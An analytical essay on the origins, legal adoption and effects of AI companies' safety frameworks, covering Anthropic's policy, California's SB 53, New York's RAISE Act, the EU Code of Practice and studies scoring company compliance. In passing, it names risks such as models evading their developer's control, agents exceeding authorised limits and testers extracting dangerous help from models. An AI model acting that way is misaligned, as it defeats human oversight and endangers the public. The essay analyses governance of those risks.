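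An institution's results can also differ from its founders' aims because conditions change. The Biden administration created the American testing institute without knowing that Trump would inherit it, so what the institute has done since 2025 is evidence of Trump's aims, not Biden's. Mixed motives cause a different problem, because each of a law's supporters may have wanted a different effect.

According to Jessop's summary, effects can explain an institution if its designers cared about long-term results and could predict them well, or if people can easily reform it and they learn enough, or compete enough, to keep what works. Company frameworks are closer to the second case than state laws are. Anthropic often revises its policy, so if it keeps a rule whose effects it has seen, it has at least accepted those effects. A state legislature may leave a disappointing law in place for years because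 nobody can gather a majority to change it.

### Two mistaken inferences

An institution isn't necessarily harmful just because its founders were looking after themselves. A company might protect its model weights only to stop rivals copying its product, but the same protection keeps out a criminal group that wants to use the model for cyberattacks. Even if David Sacks was entirely right about Anthropic's motives, it wouldn't follow that the laws the company supported are bad for the public.

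The opposite mistake is to infer from an institution's good effects that its founders meant well. For example, a company short of chips might limit each customer to 100 questions an hour. The limit would also protect the public by slowing down anyone trying thousands of prompts to get around the model's safeguards, even though the company didn't adopt it for that purpose.

People make a related mistake when they admire an institution's founders and assume that it works. The staff of ARC Evals, who developed the idea behind the first framework, were plainly worried about catastrophes. They probably tried to prevent them, but they could have failed.

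Even so, a founder's aims should shift our expectations about the institution's effects a little, because people who want something usually get closer to it than people who don't. The size of that shift depends on whether the founder still has any influence over what the institution does.

### When an origin is evidence

Founders can keep their influence through the text of a rule. If companies wrote the exemptions in a law that covers them, we should check whether those exemptions leave the risks they create unregulated. For example, if Mistral had won the exemption it sought from part of the EU's AI Act, knowing the exemption's origin would have helped us find a gap in the law.

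Origins can also shape effects through control over enforcement. Under the White House accord, the companies hire their own auditors, and an auditor who wants the same contract next year has a reason to be lenient. The companies' role in designing the checks therefore matters a good deal. It matters less under California's SB 53, where a company writes its own framework but the state can fine the company for breaking it.

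Motives also matter more when a framework leaves decisions to the discretion of the people using it. Stelling and colleagues found that most company frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and often leave it unclear who has the final say. The people making these decisions may not be the company's founders, so to predict whether a company will pause in 2027, we should ask about the motives of whoever runs it then.

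Knowing the founders' motives is most useful before we can observe an institution's effects, and it becomes less useful as we get better evidence of those effects. For example, if the accord's auditors publish detailed reports, we can judge the audits by those reports rather than by the founders' motives.

### Layering, conversion and drift

The 2010 book *Explaining Institutional Change*, edited by James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, attributes gradual change to continuing struggles over existing institutions. Political scientists in this tradition distinguish several ways an institution's use can change without anyone abolishing it.

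**Layering** means adding new rules beside or on top of old ones. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues considered the older policy more comprehensive. But the new framework may gradually become the one that matters if regulators and lawyers pay attention only to it.

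**Conversion** means putting an existing institution to a new use. The Trump administration did this in 2025, when it kept the American testing institute but directed it towards national security and the evaluation of foreign models.

**Drift** occurs when a rule stays the same but changes in the world alter its effect. If Meta's "uniquely enable" test takes account of rival models, its thresholds become harder to reach each time another company releases a model that can give the same help. Drift can also make a rule more demanding. Anthropic's pledge to pause did not constrain it in 2023 but could have stopped its training runs by 2026, mainly because its models had improved.

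Giovanni Capoccia, another political scientist, argues that institutions can enable the people who run them to channel, delay or prevent such changes. One important factor is who controls the timing of reform. A company controls the timing for its own framework. Once a legislature requires frameworks, the company can still revise the contents, but it can't decide when the requirement ends. Drift helps anyone who can delay reform, because someone who likes where a rule is drifting only has to block the update.

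### From company policies to legal duties

No law required companies to write the first frameworks in 2023. Within about two years, the EU, California and New York had built rules around the same kind of document.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | July 2025 | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| What the developer writes | A framework with tiers of risk, at least one of them beyond any current model | A framework covering its tests for dangerous capabilities and its safeguards at each threshold | A framework that describes its tests and safeguards "in detail" |
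| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office | The public | The public |
| Main dangers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Help with such weapons; cyberattacks; models that evade their developer's control | Catastrophes from misuse or loss of control |
| Legal force | Developers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act | Binding since January 2026 | Binding from January 2027 |

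The EU's version is the most elaborate. Zhang and colleagues explain that developers must estimate when they might build models beyond their highest tier, so that authorities can prepare. Developers must also set "trigger points" for extra, lighter tests, based on measures such as computing power, stage of development or number of users. Anthropic's original testing schedule already contained a trigger of this kind.

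Zhang and colleagues say governments are "independently reaching similar conclusions" about the dangers and the safeguards needed. That is plausible for the dangers, since anyone who reads about advanced AI will come across biological weapons and loss of control, but harder to believe for the form of the safeguards. A legislature could have required licences, insurance or government testing. All three jurisdictions instead chose a document in which the developer describes its own tests and safeguards, after leading companies had already published such documents and 16 companies had promised to do so at Seoul. The legislators probably copied the form, directly or through advisers who knew the company policies. Successive drafts of each text would be more reliable evidence of this than the resemblance.

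SB 53 combined layering with conversion when it brought companies' safety policies into law. It added new duties on top of the policies, which remain in place, and it also gave them a new use. Anthropic wrote its policy in 2023 to constrain itself and to influence other developers, and breaking it would mainly have damaged the company's reputation. Under SB 53, the state can use a framework against the company that wrote it. This fits Durkheim's account of how a practice can change its function while remaining much the same. It also fits Nietzsche's account, since a more powerful body has taken over a company's invention for its own ends.

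Some of the companies' influence has survived. California still lets each developer choose its own thresholds, as the original frameworks did, so a company with a vague framework has little to violate. Here the law's origin helps predict a weakness in it. But legislators and regulators also went beyond what most companies had done. The EU included harmful manipulation, while Stelling and colleagues found that only Google DeepMind's framework covered manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

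Frameworks will now be harder to remove, whether or not they work. Jessop's summary of Pierson lists several reasons why institutions survive even when they work badly. People have already paid to set them up and learned to use them, other institutions come to depend on them, and everyone adjusts their expectations. Companies have hired staff to write frameworks, three sets of rules refer to them, and auditors will soon earn money by checking them. If frameworks still exist in 2035, that alone won't show that they control harm or help AI to grow.

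### What the frameworks promise

To judge the effects of these institutions, we have to ask separately whether a promise is good, whether the company keeps it, and whether harm is reduced. A company may write an excellent framework and ignore it, or fully comply with a weak one. Even if it faithfully carries out a strong framework, determined attackers may still get past the safeguards.

Stelling and colleagues measured the first of these. Their criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. One researcher initially scored three of the groups, and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

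| Group of criteria | Median company | Best practice of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

On governance, the median company scored zero for having a dedicated risk executive, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. A company doesn't have to solve a scientific problem to appoint a risk officer, so a lack of technical knowledge can't explain these scores. It may explain the scores for analysing risks, where even a combination of every company's best practice reached only 39 per cent. Nearly all the companies also scored close to zero on looking for unidentified kinds of danger.

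The rankings depend heavily on what researchers count. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, and they ranked G42 third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were generous.

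A company could earn credit for a threshold it sets far too high or a promise it later breaks. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

### Whether companies kept their promises

The most thorough evidence on compliance concerns the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders try to break its models. Two researchers independently answered the 30 questions for each of the 16 companies, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 per cent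 of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

Companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. Protection of model weights had the lowest average, but the paper gives this as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, because the text lists Palantir at zero while a table gives it full marks.

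These scores measure disclosure more directly than compliance. A company that guards its weights well but discloses nothing about it gets a zero, and there are good reasons not to publish security details. The scores can also be too high. Companies averaged 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but many got full marks because they don't make models that produce either. Among the eight that do, the average was 84 per cent.

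Even perfect compliance with the White House commitments wouldn't show that they had any effect. Every company reported what its models can do, but companies like to advertise that anyway. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent compliance, and the eight that signed that September averaged about 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signatories' practices were already closer to what the White House asked for. If so, their higher scores reflect those existing practices rather than an effect of signing.

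Sharing non-public information with the government is a more promising sign of changed behaviour, because companies have less commercial reason to do it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for this, both through agreements with the American testing institute. The institute did not yet exist when these companies signed the commitments, so it may deserve more credit for the sharing than the commitments do.

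### What would show a reduction in harm

Stelling and colleagues estimate that companies could substantially improve safety by adopting their peers' best provisions. They assume that better frameworks reduce risk, which no study has yet tested for the catastrophes that frameworks address.

Even a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that frameworks work. If they cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the chance of such a decade would rise only from about 90 per cent to 95 per cent. Researchers would have to measure how often more frequent failures occur, such as outside testers getting a model to give dangerous help, intruders reaching model weights, or agents exceeding their authorised limits.

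They would also need to know what would have happened without the framework. Suppose testers get dangerous help from one company's models in 40 per cent of attempts before it adopts a framework and in 10 per cent afterwards. Over the same period, the rate at a similar company without a framework falls from 38 to 15 per cent. The first company's rate fell by 30 percentage points and the second's by 23, so the framework accounts for at most about 7 points of the improvement. Even that estimate is too high if the first company had already planned better safeguards and adopted the framework to announce them.

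Few developers could serve as that comparison. Chinese developers without a framework, such as DeepSeek, differ from the American companies in many other ways and publish less about their tests. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will help little because it will cover largely the same developers as California's.

An experiment within a company would be more practical. A developer could add a safeguard to randomly chosen test sessions and compare how often attackers succeed with and without it. This would show whether the safeguard works, but not whether the framework is why the company uses it. To show that, researchers would need records of a decision in which the safeguard threatened to delay a launch, someone proposed dropping it, and the company kept it because of the framework.

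They would also have to track whether blocked attackers get help elsewhere. If a safeguard stops 90 of every 100 dangerous requests, but 60 of those 90 then succeed with another company's model, it has prevented 30 successful requests, not 90.
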